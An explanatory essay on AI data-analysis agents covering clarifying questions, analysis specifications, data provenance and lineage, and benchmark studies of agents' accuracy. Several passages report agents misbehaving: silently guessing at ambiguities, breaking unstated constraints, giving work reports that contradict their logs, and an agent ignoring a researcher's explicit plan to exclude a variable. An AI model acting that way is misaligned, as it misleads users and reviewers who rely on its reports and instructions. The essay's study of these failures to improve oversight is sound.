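Some gaps are missing facts about the person asking. *ABISS* (2026) calls these "Missing User Knowledge" and gives the user's department as an example. The "we" in the director's question could be one of these gaps if she runs sales only in Ireland. There is a valid query for each country, so she has to say which country she means.

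### Right answers that rest on guesses

Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, offer a way to measure whether an agent asks about what it can't look up. For a request *q*, they write the set of ambiguities that need an answer from the user as

$$A^*(q) = \{z_1, \ldots, z_m\}$$

During an interaction τ, the agent asks about some of them, and those form the subset *A*(τ). *Ambiguity recall* is the share it asks about:

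$$\text{Recall}(\tau) = \frac{|A(\tau)|}{|A^*(q)|}$$

*Execution accuracy* (EA) is 1 if the agent's final query returns the same result as the reference query, and 0 otherwise. *Grounded success* (GS) requires a correct result and a question about every ambiguity:

$$GS(\tau) = \mathbf{1}\left[\,EA = 1 \ \text{and}\ A(\tau) = A^*(q)\,\right]$$

If an agent fails to ask about one or more ambiguities, Li and colleagues call a correct result an *ungrounded success* and a wrong result a *silent failure*. A silent failure is narrower than a silent error, which can also happen when the agent has asked about every ambiguity.

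The shop's question has three ambiguities in this sense. Suppose the agent asks about activity and refunds, learns that the director wants orders the shop didn't refund, and assumes she means the calendar quarter. It has asked about two of the three ambiguities, so its recall is two thirds, and it returns 2. If she meant the financial quarter, the right count is also 2, so the agent is correct by luck, which is an ungrounded success. If she meant the financial quarter but wanted refunded orders included, the same assumption would have given 4 instead of 3, which is a silent failure.

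Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, an older model than the one that led Argo-Bench, on BIRD-Lite, a set of 171 database questions with an average of 3.6 ambiguities each. The model got 22.8% right when it had to answer in a single turn and 74.3% right when it could explore the database and question a simulated user, though some of that gain may come from exploring rather than asking. When it could ask, it asked about only 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities on average. It answered 33.9% of all the questions correctly without guessing and 40.4% correctly with at least one guess, so more than half of its correct answers relied on guessing.

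Forcing the agent to ask more questions raised its accuracy from 64.9% with two to 88.9% with ten. With ten, an average of 4.8 questions matched an annotated ambiguity, 2.9 were about things that weren't critical, and 1.8 had no answer in the task. Li and colleagues consider this inefficient, but whether it is depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If the count decides a pricing policy, the director may be happy to spend a few minutes on four or five pointless questions. None of the methods in the study that asked fewer questions reached 88.9%.

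Telling the agent to plan its questions first only partly worked. It planned 4.1 questions on average but asked only 3.3. After a few answers, or a further look at the data, it often wrote the query without asking the rest. When it was given all the database documentation at the start, it asked fewer questions, and accuracy fell from 74.3% to 69.6%. Similarly, some strong models stopped looking at the data when they had a semantic layer.

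### A list that the agent has to empty

Li and colleagues' own method, PlanPool, takes the list of questions out of the model's control. It works as follows:

1. The agent explores the database.
2. It writes a ranked list of questions for the user, and the harness stores the list.
3. At each turn, the agent can ask the question at the top of the list, drop one that no longer matters, add a new one, or explore further. It has no other way to question the user.
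4. The harness accepts a final query only when the list is empty.

In one example, a user wants a museum's artefacts ranked to show which need urgent care. The agent lists five questions. It first asks which score to use, and the user chooses the Conservation Priority Index. The agent then drops a question about a different score, which is no longer relevant. Next, it asks whether a column called ConservePriorityScore holds the index. The user says it doesn't, and that the index has to be calculated from several ratings. The agent adds a question about the formula and asks it next. In the last two answers, the user confirms that "historical era" means the dynasty column and that the highest scores should come first. The agent submits a query, and it passes.

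On BIRD-Lite, PlanPool raised ambiguity recall from 73.9% to 87.5% and accuracy from 74.3% to 81.3%, and reduced silent failures from 17.0% to 8.2%. The number of questions per task rose from 2.3 to 4.2.

The results are less encouraging on BIRD-Full, a larger set, where silent failures fell from 19.1% to 8.4% but accuracy was 67.1% with or without the list. Since the share of wrong answers didn't change, wrong answers after a full set of questions must have risen from 13.8% to 24.5%. Li and colleagues count an ambiguity as addressed once the agent asks about it, whatever the agent then does with the reply. The extra questions did leave a record of what the user wanted, which a reviewer could compare with the query.

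### The people in these tests aren't real

The user in these experiments was also Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, it first judged whether the task contained an answer, then wrote a reply using the matching part of the reference query. The reference query settled in advance what this simulated user wanted, whereas the director may not have decided what "active" means until somebody asks her.

Li and colleagues also selected the tasks. They gave the agent every clarification in advance and kept only the tasks it then solved, which left 171 of 300 in BIRD-Lite and 225 of 600 in BIRD-Full. This selection makes sense for comparing ways of asking questions, but it also shows that a complete specification doesn't guarantee a correct result. On the other 129 BIRD-Lite tasks, the agent failed to match the reference answer even with every annotated ambiguity explained, either because it wrote a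 bad query or because the reference was wrong.

Simulated users can also give bad answers. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personas. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said. Of the replies, 78% added details that weren't in the task and 9% contradicted it. Attempts with a contradictory reply scored 0.14 on average, against 0.29 for the others. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four personas said 2025 or 2026, but the site only had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. This may be a fault of the simulation, but real people also misremember what their data cover. An agent that had checked the site first could have told the user that it only had data for 2024.

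### How low is a low budget?

In *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built their benchmark, ConDABench, from published analyses. A language model read 338 articles and notebooks about public datasets and extracted questions together with the answers the articles gave. The articles rarely included the code or explained how their authors had cleaned the data and set thresholds. So one agent wrote analysis code, and another compared its output with the published answer and sent hints until the two matched. Of 2,398 questions, 1,420 remained. Human experts checked 275 of these and found nothing to correct in 92.7%.

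A simulated user answers the agent's questions by referring to the code. In the running example, the question is how the ratings of low-budget horror films relate to their budgets, and the published correlation is −0.1259. Neither the question nor the article extract defines "low-budget". The code sets the limit at $1,000,000, and the simulated user reveals that figure only if the agent asks.

The code-writing agent reconstructed this limit by trying different thresholds until the correlation matched. A matching result doesn't always identify the definition behind it, as the two counts of 2 in the shop's table show. An accidental match to four decimal places is much less likely than an accidental match on a count of 2, but the original author could still have cleaned the data differently.

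OpenAI's o3 did best, but it scored only 54.4% on the 103 tasks that had taken three or more rounds to reconstruct. The models tested were from 2025 and earlier, so that figure is out of date. Newer models tended to score higher with shorter conversations, and this trend may be more durable. Dutta and colleagues conclude that models are learning to do more with less interaction and aren't necessarily getting better at long collaborations. But an agent that guessed the $1,000,000 limit gets the same correctness score as one that asked for it, so some of the improvement could be ungrounded success.

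### What is it for?

The museum query that passed its test has a problem that no question about definitions brought up. The user's formula was

$$\text{CPI} = \frac{(h + r + c)(10 - s)}{30}$$

where *h*, *r* and *c* are ratings of historical significance, research value and cultural importance, and *s* is the condition, from 1 for excellent to 10 for critical. An artefact whose ratings add up to 20 scores 6 if it is in excellent condition and 0 if it is in critical condition. The query puts the highest scores first, so artefacts in critical condition end up at the bottom of a list that is supposed to show which need urgent care. Perhaps the museum has a reason to treat well-preserved pieces first, but the request doesn't suggest one. An agent with a clear idea of the purpose would have had grounds to query the formula.

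In one Argo-Bench task, a delivery company wants to cut $9.6 million from the $24 million a year it pays in courier bonuses, and the agent must decide where and when to cut. The company pays these bonuses to avoid surge pay, the extra it offers couriers at busy times, but the basic prompt doesn't include this reason.

GPT-6 Astra found that the company had withheld bonuses at random in some zones and hours (a *holdout*), and used this to estimate the effect of bonuses. It then cut them where they added the fewest courier hours. In the simulator, its plan loses $86,281, while cutting every bonus by the same share would have saved $402,037. Claude Opus 5.5 identified that bonuses reduced surge pay, and cut them where each bonus dollar saved the least surge pay. Its plan saves $3.09 million, close to the maximum of $3.12 million. Both plans met the budget, and Astra's statistics were careful,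 but Astra had worked toward the wrong objective.

When the prompt stated what the bonuses were for and that a holdout existed, the average score across 47 combinations of model and effort rose from 18.5 to 61.7. Astra's score rose from 0 to 74.9, but three combinations scored lower. The prompt added both pieces of information at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The dollar figures also depend on the simulator's model of how couriers respond.

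Even a good agent needs to be told the objective. Opus inferred one without help, but it was the bonuses' effect, which may not be the company's reason for paying them. A company might pay the same bonuses to stop couriers leaving for a competitor, and then the cheapest cuts would be somewhere else. Similarly, the director needs to know how much stock her discount moved if its purpose is to clear old stock, or how many lapsed customers came back if its purpose is to win them back.

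But a longer prompt isn't always better. In another task, the agent had to find the thieves among 308 couriers who had received a warning. The longer prompt included the advice that the company's past decisions showed what a thief looked like. Those decisions were a poor guide, because 254 of the 456 couriers the company had earlier warned but never removed were thieves. Astra trained its models on the decisions and caught none of the 78 thieves. With a shorter prompt that left out this advice, it caught 40. The average score across all the models tested was 8.8 with the longer prompt and 32.0 with the shorter one. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the bad advice may not explain the whole gap. Still, a person who isn't sure that evidence is sound should say so or leave it out.

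### What OpenAI's agent knows in advance

Companies can write down the parts of a specification that stay the same, such as the definition of "active", so that nobody has to restate them every week. OpenAI's internal data agent is the best-described example, and Xu and colleagues list its six layers of context.

| Layer | What it contains | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Table usage | Column names and types, which tables feed which, past queries | The company's data systems |
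| Human annotations | What tables and columns mean to the business, and their known faults | Experts, by hand |
| Codex enrichment | What a table includes, what it leaves out and how often it changes | Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which reads the code that builds the table |
| Institutional knowledge | Product launches, outages, code names, official definitions of metrics | Staff messages and documents |
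| Memory | Corrections and unusual filters | Users and the agent, during their work |
| Runtime context | The current contents of tables | The agent's own live queries |

People write more of this than the second row shows. The official definitions of metrics are in documents that staff wrote for each other. Staff also write test questions about important metrics, each with a "golden" query that gives the expected result, and software regularly compares the agent's answers with those results. A golden query is itself a precise definition, so if finance wrote one for active customers, it would have to settle all three choices in the shop's example.

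When a user corrects the agent, it offers to save the correction as a personal or global memory, which the user can edit later. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the agent took 82 seconds to answer a question about daily users of image generation with memory, but was still working after more than 22 minutes without it. This is a single case from the company that built the agent, and it shows speed rather than accuracy.

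A shared memory can also spread one person's definition to people who never agreed to it. If the director saved "active means anyone who logged in" for the whole company, finance's next count could rise even if the business hadn't changed. Someone has to own each shared definition and approve changes to it.

### Can the agent infer the definitions?

A sceptic could reply that people don't need to write all this down, because agents can infer what they mean from the code and old queries. Xu and colleagues partly agree, because the code that fills a table contains assumptions that don't appear in the table. For instance, their agent can learn from the code whether a table covers only traffic from OpenAI's own ChatGPT products. A person who writes table descriptions by hand could easily miss that detail or let the description go out of date.

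But code records what somebody once decided to compute. Suppose marketing's weekly email counts logins while finance's report counts orders that weren't refunded. An agent that reads both programs can find the shop's two definitions, but it can't tell from them which one the director wants. Choosing the more common one would favour whichever department runs more queries. Code can also be wrong. If a program counts test accounts by mistake, an agent that treats the program as the definition will repeat the mistake.

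Past queries are even less reliable. Emma Tang, OpenAI's head of data infrastructure, told VentureBeat that most of the company's query history wasn't helpful because people had only been glancing at a few rows. Her team marked official dashboards and executive reports as the "source of truth" and gave everything else less weight. The agent could then infer definitions from good examples, but only because analysts had already worked out how to represent the data and her team had decided whose work to trust. The team also got better results from a small amount of accurate context than from a large amount of mixed quality.

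So the reply is strongest for metrics that a company computes often and in only one way. It is much weaker for new questions, for terms that departments define differently, and for the purpose of the work. Even where the reply fails, inference can save the person some effort. An agent that has read finance's code could tell the director that finance counts only customers with an order that wasn't refunded, and ask whether to do the same. She could then confirm a definition instead of writing one.

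### Rules that nobody mentions

Questions are also a poor way to uncover limits on what the agent may do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and made one kind of information vague or missing at a time: the goal, the context (such as which source to use), or the constraints (such as which files were off limits). It tested five models in four harnesses, with 20,160 runs in total.

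Unclear goals reduced the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context led agents to process about 67,000 more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per run. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points, but they cut the share of runs that obeyed the constraints by 73.0 points.

That last figure is partly a result of the design, because the graders enforced rules that the agents hadn't seen and the environments included forbidden tools alongside permitted ones. But real workplaces have unwritten rules too. A missing goal often leads to unfinished work or a question, but an agent that is missing a constraint finishes the work, and the user may never notice that it broke a rule.

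Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, but Huang and colleagues estimated that answers would have let the agents finish much of the unfinished work and would have prevented few of the violations. This makes sense, since an agent has little reason to ask about a rule it hasn't been told about. If the shop's contract forbids matching the purchased marketing list to customer records, the director has to say so before the agent starts.

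### A specification for the shop

The table below is a completed specification for the director's question. She has chosen to use the calendar quarter and leave out refunded orders. The discount details are invented.

| Item | What the director states |
|---|---|
| Decision served | Whether to end the 10% discount on 1 November. The discount exists to win back customers who haven't ordered for six months. In August the shop withheld it from a random tenth of them. |
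| Metric | (a) The number of different customers with at least one order that the shop had not fully refunded by 5 October. (b) For lapsed customers, the share who ordered again and the profit per customer, with and without the discount. |
| Population | Everyone who ordered through the website, including people who didn't log in. Orders with the same email address belong to the same customer. |
| Boundary dates | For (a), from the start of 1 July 2026 to the end of 30 September 2026, UK time. For (b), August and September. |
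| Exclusions | Test accounts, staff orders and trade buyers. |
| Permitted sources | The order, refund and customer tables in the billing system, and the record of who was offered the discount. Not the bought-in marketing list. |
| Stopping conditions | Stop and ask if any day in the period has no orders, if total sales differ from finance's figure by more than 1%, or if a choice not covered here changes the count by more than 5%. Don't contact customers or change prices. |

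For the ten-customer table, this gives a count of 2 (Cai and Eli). The refund cut-off matters because refunds arrive late. If Eli returned his August order on 20 October, a query without the cut-off would give 2 today and 1 next month for the same quarter.

Writing down the purpose also shows that the director needs metric (b) as well as the count. The number of active customers doesn't show whether the discount brought any of them back, which is the second half of her question. The comparison with the random tenth lets her measure that, much as the holdout did for the courier bonuses.

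The specification gives a reviewer something to compare the query with. It doesn't tell the agent which tables to join or which statistical method to use, partly because of OpenAI's experience with overly prescriptive instructions and partly because the director probably doesn't know. It also doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it, since agents sometimes depart from written plans.

Most of the specification can be reused. Once sales and finance agree on the definition of an active customer, the exclusions and the permitted sources, these can go into the shop's shared definitions. Reaching that agreement may take longer than any single analysis, but afterwards the director only has to supply the decision, the dates and anything unusual about the request.

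## How can anyone tell where the data and the numbers came from?

The director's specification lists the tables that the agent may use, but it doesn't establish what they contain. Four questions remain about each table: who collected the data and why, what event creates a row, what people and programs have done to the data since, and whether the shop may use the data for this purpose. An agent can partly answer each question from *metadata*, the information that a database or catalogue keeps about its tables, such as column names, creation dates and descriptions. The data's owner, the person responsible for them, has to supply the rest.

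### What the metadata leave out

Metadata usually show which account created a table and which system fills it, but rarely why anyone collected the data. Suppose the shop bought its marketing list from a seller who built it from prize draw entries. The people on it probably like a bargain more than most, so a test on them would exaggerate the effect of a discount. The agent has only a file name and an upload date, so the seller would have to explain how people got onto the list.

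Column names and sample rows give a rough idea of what event creates a row, but they can mislead. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that simulates companies and their data. In its simulated music store, test accounts place orders every night, so some order rows aren't sales. The store also refunded some orders outside the database after an outage during a flash sale. An agent querying the database might spot the accounts that order every night, but it can't find those refunds because they never created rows. The simulation has policy documents that explain both the test orders and the refunds, but in a real shop, the person who handled the refunds may be the only one who knows about them.

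Later changes are easier to follow when programs make them, because programs leave code and logs. Manual edits often leave less evidence. If someone deleted forty rows from the customer file in a spreadsheet, the only sign may be a newer modification date.

An agent can read a licence file or a label in the catalogue, but access to a table isn't permission to use it for every purpose. The contract for the marketing list may limit its use, and data-protection law can add restrictions. Whoever manages the contract has to say whether this use falls within its terms.

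### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, describes a general model for recording provenance in *PROV-DM* (2013). The model has three types, connected by seven core relations. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a table or a number on a dashboard. An *activity*, such as a query, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent*, which can be a person, an organisation or running software, bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity.

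| Relation | What it connects | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| wasGeneratedBy | Entity to activity | The query produced the count |
| used | Activity to entity | The query read the refunds table |
| wasInformedBy | Activity to activity | The query read a table that the nightly import had produced |
| wasDerivedFrom | Entity to entity | The count depends on the refunds table |
| wasAttributedTo | Entity to agent | The finance team answers for the refunds table |
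| wasAssociatedWith | Activity to agent | The data agent ran the query |
| actedOnBehalfOf | Agent to agent | The data agent worked for the sales director |

The last relation suits AI-assisted work because W3C specifies that whoever delegates a task keeps some responsibility for its outcome. The record can list both the software that ran the query and the director who asked for it.

*Lineage* is the part of provenance that traces a figure back through each transformation to its source tables. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026), in *DataTrace*, give the example of a dashboard that shows revenue of $124 million for a day when the right figure is $127 million. No program reported an error. In W3C's terms, the lineage looks like this:

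```text
kpi_daily_revenue = $124M      (the number on the dashboard)
  wasGeneratedBy: daily total
    used: fct_revenue
      wasGeneratedBy: revenue build
        used: stg_payments
          wasGeneratedBy: conversion to dollars
            used: payments as received
            used: stg_fx_rates     (the previous day's exchange rates)
```

The names with underscores come from the example, and the rest is illustrative. The fault is three tables away from the dashboard. A shifted date made the exchange-rate table supply the previous day's rates, so every later step ran correctly but used the wrong amounts.

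In the W3C model, a record that an activity used something doesn't prove that the result depends on it. W3C compares this to a painter who mixes a colour and never puts it on the canvas. Similarly, a data agent may open five tables and take its answer from two, so a log of every table it opened doesn't show which ones the answer came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, makes a related distinction between what influenced an agent and what supports its conclusion. A false note in an agent's memory can cause it to act, but the note isn't evidence for the agent's conclusion.

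Entities also have *fixed* aspects, so W3C treats a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge as potentially different entities. Similarly, the shop's customer table before and after an overnight update can be two entities with one name, so a record must include the time or version as well as the name.

The standard is older than language-model agents. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends it to workflows that such agents steer.

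### Tracing a single column

A lineage of whole tables shows only that revenue depends on payments and exchange rates. *Column-level lineage* shows which columns it depends on. Software can work this out by reading the query:

```sql
CREATE TABLE daily_revenue AS
SELECT p.day, SUM(p.amount * r.rate) AS revenue
FROM payments p
JOIN rates r ON p.day = r.day AND p.currency = r.currency
WHERE p.is_test = 0
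GROUP BY p.day;
```

The revenue column takes its values from `amount` and `rate`. The columns `day`, `currency` and `is_test` don't enter the sum, but they determine which rows it includes and which rate applies to each. A good lineage records both kinds of dependence. If the finance team later finds a mistake in `rate`, it can use the lineage to list every figure that needs correcting and leave the rest alone.

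This works as long as the whole calculation is in queries that the software can read. But data agents often copy rows into Python, change them in memory, save them to a temporary file, and load that file again several steps later. The database log then shows a query that read the payments table and, later, a new table with no recorded source. *Demonstration of BobFlow* (Bai, Huang and Li, 2026) points out that keeping versions of the code doesn't solve this, because the outputs are often in memory, temporary files, charts and console logs. For example, the same script may write a file called `clean.csv` on two different days, and only the later version survives.

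### A diagram instead of a script

Bai and colleagues' remedy, BobFlow, has the agent build the analysis as a diagram. Each step is a box, such as "scan", "filter" or "join", and arrows show where each box gets its data. At every turn the language model adds, removes or edits boxes, and an engine runs the diagram. The model then gets a summary of the diagram and of each box's output. After each action, the system saves a version of the diagram with a pointer to every box's result. An analyst can open any earlier version, look at the data between two steps, and start a new branch from there.

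In the demonstration, an analyst called Alice asks for the average rating of each film genre. She notices missing values, opens the join, and finds that about 20% of its records have no rating. A later box of Python code drops those records. Alice tells the agent to count missing ratings as zero instead, and the genres' ratings fall by 0.6. This is roughly the expected drop, since turning a fifth of the records into zeros lowers an average of 3 to 2.4. The diagram helped Alice find the step and change it, but her change is doubtful, because a film that nobody rated did not get a rating of zero.

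Bai and colleagues compared BobFlow with an agent that wrote scripts on the 104 tasks of KramaBench. With GPT-5-mini, BobFlow raised accuracy from 63.5% to 76.9% and cut the cost per task from 2.0 to 1.7 cents. With GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 79.1% and the cost fell from 9.6 to 8.4 cents. Both models are now old, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher with ordinary tools in Sourati and colleagues' study, so a stronger model might gain less. The comparison didn't measure whether the diagram helped people trace figures or find mistakes faster, which is the main reason to want it. The diagram may still not show what happens to each column inside a box of free-form Python, like the one that dropped the missing ratings.

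### Do agents notice a bad table?

A complete lineage can still lead back to the wrong table. SynthCorp tests whether agents choose the right one. It runs routine events, such as daily sales, and disruptive ones, such as a policy change, on a simulated calendar. Each event changes a company's tables and documents. Zhang and colleagues can check the reference answers using a log of every change, which the agents can't see. They tested three models on 256 questions about seven sets of company data, the largest with about 1,400 tables.

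Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting 54.6% of questions right when it saw only the table definitions and 88.8% when it could also read the documents and run queries. The second figure rises to 94% if differences in format are ignored.

In 68% of tasks for the largest company and 63% for a logistics firm, the right table had redundant copies that could be mistaken for it. At the logistics firm, an auditor had frozen a copy of the invoices on day 12, and a copy of the bank transactions stopped updating on day 18. Opus scored 86.0% there with documents and queries and 82.5% from the table definitions alone, a difference of two runs out of 57. It may have been able to rule out most of the copies by their names alone.

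An official table can also be the wrong one for the question. One task asked how many members of a loyalty scheme were at the Bronze level on 21 August 2026. The company reassigned the levels on 26 August and overwrote the old ones, but a history table kept the earlier values with their dates. Opus used the current table and counted 880 members in all 12 of its runs, three in each set-up. The right answer was 826. It got the task's other seven columns right every time. The history table appeared in its tool output in two runs, but Opus never queried it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also failed all 12 of its runs. The draft answer key contained the same mistake until a panel of language models checked it against the hidden log.

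These scores may overstate the agents' ability, because few companies have documentation as good as SynthCorp's. In SynthCorp, 91% of the facts that agents needed from documents named the exact table, column or code, and 93% of the documents included pieces of SQL.

DataTrace tests whether an agent can trace a known problem to its cause. Kwok and colleagues put faults into working databases, including empty values, duplicate keys, shifted dates and renamed columns. They gave each agent a symptom, asked it to name the faulty object, and recorded what it opened. Seven commercial models each attempted 64 tasks twice. They named the right cause 48% of the time on average, ranging from 19.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 68.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The stronger models did fairly well on duplicate keys and wrong joins, but every model did poorly on empty values and renamed columns. Accuracy fell towards zero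 when the fault was five steps from the symptom, although few tasks were that deep.

On average, 18% of a model's correct answers were unsupported, meaning that the agent had inspected less than half of the path from the fault to the symptom. All 75 unsupported answers came from tasks with a visible failure, such as an error message that could reveal the cause. All 105 correct answers about silent faults were supported. This is mildly reassuring for cases like the $124 million dashboard, but the agents in this test knew that something was wrong. An agent given the sales director's request for a count would have no such warning.

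An agent can also leave data out. In a case from *DAComp* (2025), another benchmark, an agent omitted two required sources and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, 23% too few. Less is known about data from outside the company. Ma and colleagues found that live external sources were common in the companies they interviewed, but left these sources out of their benchmark, partly because they couldn't keep finding and correcting the faults in them.

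### Does the source support the number?

A report can link each number to the cells or the query behind it. *TraceBack* (2026) scores links to cells by precision, the share of cited cells that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant cells that the agent cited. The same measures work for rows. If an agent cites the rows of Cai, Eli and Fay for the shop's count of 2, its recall is 100% but its precision is 67%. The query is a more useful citation for a count like this, because it also shows why the other eight customers were left out.

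*DataSTORM* (2026) describes a system that writes reports with a query behind its numbers. Its developers checked 50 numbers from 18 reports by hand. The number matched the cited result in 43 cases (86%) and didn't match in five, and the match was unclear in two. The query answered the question in 47 cases, and the developers were unsure about the other three. With a sample this small, the true share of matching numbers could plausibly be from 74% to 93%.

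Software can catch the five mismatches. The system in *From Question-First to Analyst-First* (2026) reruns each number's query before publication and withholds any number it can't reproduce. This check shows that the number matches its query, but not that the query uses the right business definition.

The remaining errors can be large. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three agents 540 questions about American company filings. One question was how many shares of the games company Take-Two the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which it had copied correctly from a real filing, but that was the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645. Zhu and colleagues call this "right number, wrong account". In another case, Claude Opus 5.5 read a column of dollars as thousands of dollars and turned $542 into $0.54 million.

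NumTrace checks separately whether a number matches its source, whether it means what the report claims, and whether the cited source supports both. In the table, the first three figures are shares of the claims that the scoring program could check, and the last is the share of claims it couldn't check.

| Agent | Number matches | Source supports claim | Right number, wrong account | Not scored |
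|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 92.4% | 6.2% | 36.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 93.2% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 95.2% | 78.1% | 14.9% | 20.8% |

The agents almost never miscopied a number. On questions about investment groups, about 91% of their numbers matched the source, but fewer than half meant what the agents claimed. Even that share may be too high, because a financial analyst who reviewed 14 of the group claims whose meaning the program had accepted as correct judged 11 of them wrong. These results rest on only nine groups, and the agents could run no more than six searches per question, so some of the errors came from filings they never saw. Still, a reader who confirms that a number appears in the cited source is checking something the agents already do well. It is more useful to check whose number it is, what period it covers and what unit it is in.

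### What the record should contain

For each number, Zhu and colleagues record its exact place in the source, what the agent claims it refers to, what it actually refers to there, how the agent calculated it, and the first stage at which an error appears. For new questions, a company can record only the source, the claim and the calculation, because the other two items depend on a reference answer. The table adds what a reviewer would need to know about the work as a whole.

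| Item | What software can log | What a person must attest |
|---|---|---|
| Source and extraction time | Table, version, time of reading, number of rows | That this was the right source, and what event creates a row |
| Owner | The name in the catalogue | That they accept the role and know the data |
| Terms of use | The licence or contract and its expiry date | That this use falls within the terms |
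| Code | Every query and script, with its output | Nothing, if all the code ran inside the logged system |
| Model version | Model name, harness and any settings that the vendor exposes | Nothing |
| Prompts | The request, standing instructions, saved memories and replies | What people agreed about the request outside the chat |
| Failed and repeated runs | Every start, crash, retry and result | Why they chose this run over the others |
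| Manual changes | Edits made inside the logged system | Edits made anywhere else, and the reason for each |

The log can't always capture even the technical items. Zhu and colleagues ran two of their agents through command-line tools that didn't expose the settings that control randomness, so nobody could have recorded those settings. Failed runs need particular care, because an agent that restarts after a crash may report only its second result.

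The harness, not the agent, should write this record. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 339 statements in which programming agents contradicted the records of their work or claimed more than those records could establish. These cases don't show how often agents misreport their work, but a summary such as "I checked the totals against finance" is weak evidence without the query used for the check.

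A log that the agent can edit is not much better. One safeguard is a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Zhu and colleagues used one to confirm that every test ran on the same set of filings. If the shop stores the hash where the agent can't reach it, a reviewer can detect later changes to the log. Wang and colleagues found few reports of such protection among the systems they surveyed.

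A hash can show that a statement in the right-hand column hasn't changed, but not that it was true. Attestations also go out of date. If the shop starts taking telephone orders in November and staff enter them in the same table, the owner's description of a row will be wrong from then on, but every log entry will still look normal.

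## What goes wrong when the code runs, and what should be checked?

A log shows which queries and scripts an agent ran, but somebody still has to judge whether they were the right ones. One of the most detailed studies of what can go wrong comes from medicine and uses *survival analysis*, the statistics of the time until an event, such as a death, a machine failure or a cancelled subscription. A *hazard ratio* compares the rate of the event in two groups. A ratio of 2 means that, at any given moment, among members who haven't yet had the event, the rate in the first group is twice that in the second.

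### Twenty-seven runs on one eye study

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a published study of neovascular age-related macular degeneration. This eye disease damages central vision, and doctors treat it with injections into the eye. The original study, which Fu led, covered 7,802 eyes and 118,255 visits at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Fu's team had released the data and script, so Wu and colleagues could compare the agent's results and code with a validated analysis.

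The agent worked at three levels of instruction:

- With the data alone, it proposed two research questions.
- With an aim, in the form of three outcomes to study, it wrote an *analysis plan* and then carried it out. An analysis plan is a document, written before the analysis, that fixes the cohort (the cases to include), variables, model and reporting.
- With a plan that the researchers had drafted from the original paper's methods, it only had to carry out the analysis.

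Wu and colleagues ran each level three times in each of three versions of Claude, for 27 runs in total. Chat is the ordinary conversational version, Code writes and runs files on the user's computer, and Cowork works most independently and can choose its own programming language.

The nine runs with data alone produced 18 questions. Two graders gave them an average of 4.2 out of 5 for importance but only 3.0 for novelty, and the more novel ones tended to need information that the dataset lacked. The other 18 runs had to analyse the data, and 17 finished. The agent chose suitable statistical methods in all nine plans it wrote.

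The table shows results for one of the three outcomes, how soon an eye can read at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The hazard ratio is for the eye's starting vision. The published figure means that an eye starting with five more letters reaches 70 letters at 1.434 times the rate.

| Instruction | Version | Eyes included in each run | Hazard ratio in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published analysis | | 5,978 | 1.434 |
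| Aim only | Chat | 5,794; 5,794; 5,794 | crashed; 1.075 per letter; 1.075 per letter |
| Aim only | Code | 5,794; 5,794; 5,794 | 1.075 per letter in all three |
| Aim only | Cowork | 5,978; 5,978; 5,794 | 1.427; 1.329; 1.427 |
| Researchers' plan | Chat | 5,978; 5,978; 5,978 | 1.260; 1.219; 1.430 |
| Researchers' plan | Code | 5,978; 5,978; 5,978 | 1.264; 1.436; 1.430 |
| Researchers' plan | Cowork | 5,978; 5,809; failed | 1.433; 1.261; failed |

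### The missing eyes

All six Chat and Code runs given only the aim included 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. Wu and colleagues traced the difference to a strict inequality in the code, which excluded 184 eyes with values exactly at a limit. The original analysis included these eyes. One Cowork run has the same count, so it probably made the same mistake.

The code ran without error, and the headline result hardly changed. All 17 completed runs put the median time to reach 70 letters at 2.03 or 2.04 years, so a reviewer who checked only the median would not have noticed the missing eyes. They were 3% of the cohort, but a boundary error can exclude a much larger share. If a shop offers free delivery from £50, many customers will spend exactly £50, and a filter for orders "above £50" will exclude them all.

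Repeating the analysis in Chat or Code didn't expose the fault either, because all three runs in each had the same fault. In separate sessions with no files attached, the model could recall that the published study had included 5,978 eyes, but the agent still reported the number its own code produced.

### An excluded variable

The researchers' plan largely solved the boundary problem. According to the article's text, every completed run with the plan had the right cohort, although the article's table lists one with 5,809 eyes. But the agent made another error in all eight completed runs. It included the number of injections in the *Cox model*, the formula that estimates hazard ratios while taking other variables into account, even though the researchers had told it in the plan to leave that number out and explained why.

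A doctor may give more injections because an eye is responding badly, so the number of injections can absorb part of the effect of starting vision. The hazard ratio fell to between 1.219 and 1.264 in four of the eight runs but stayed close to 1.434 in the other four. It isn't clear why the same addition changed only half of the results. The run that Wu and colleagues rate as the most accurate is one of the four that stayed close to 1.434, so a reviewer who compared only its result with the published one would have approved a formula that didn't follow the plan.

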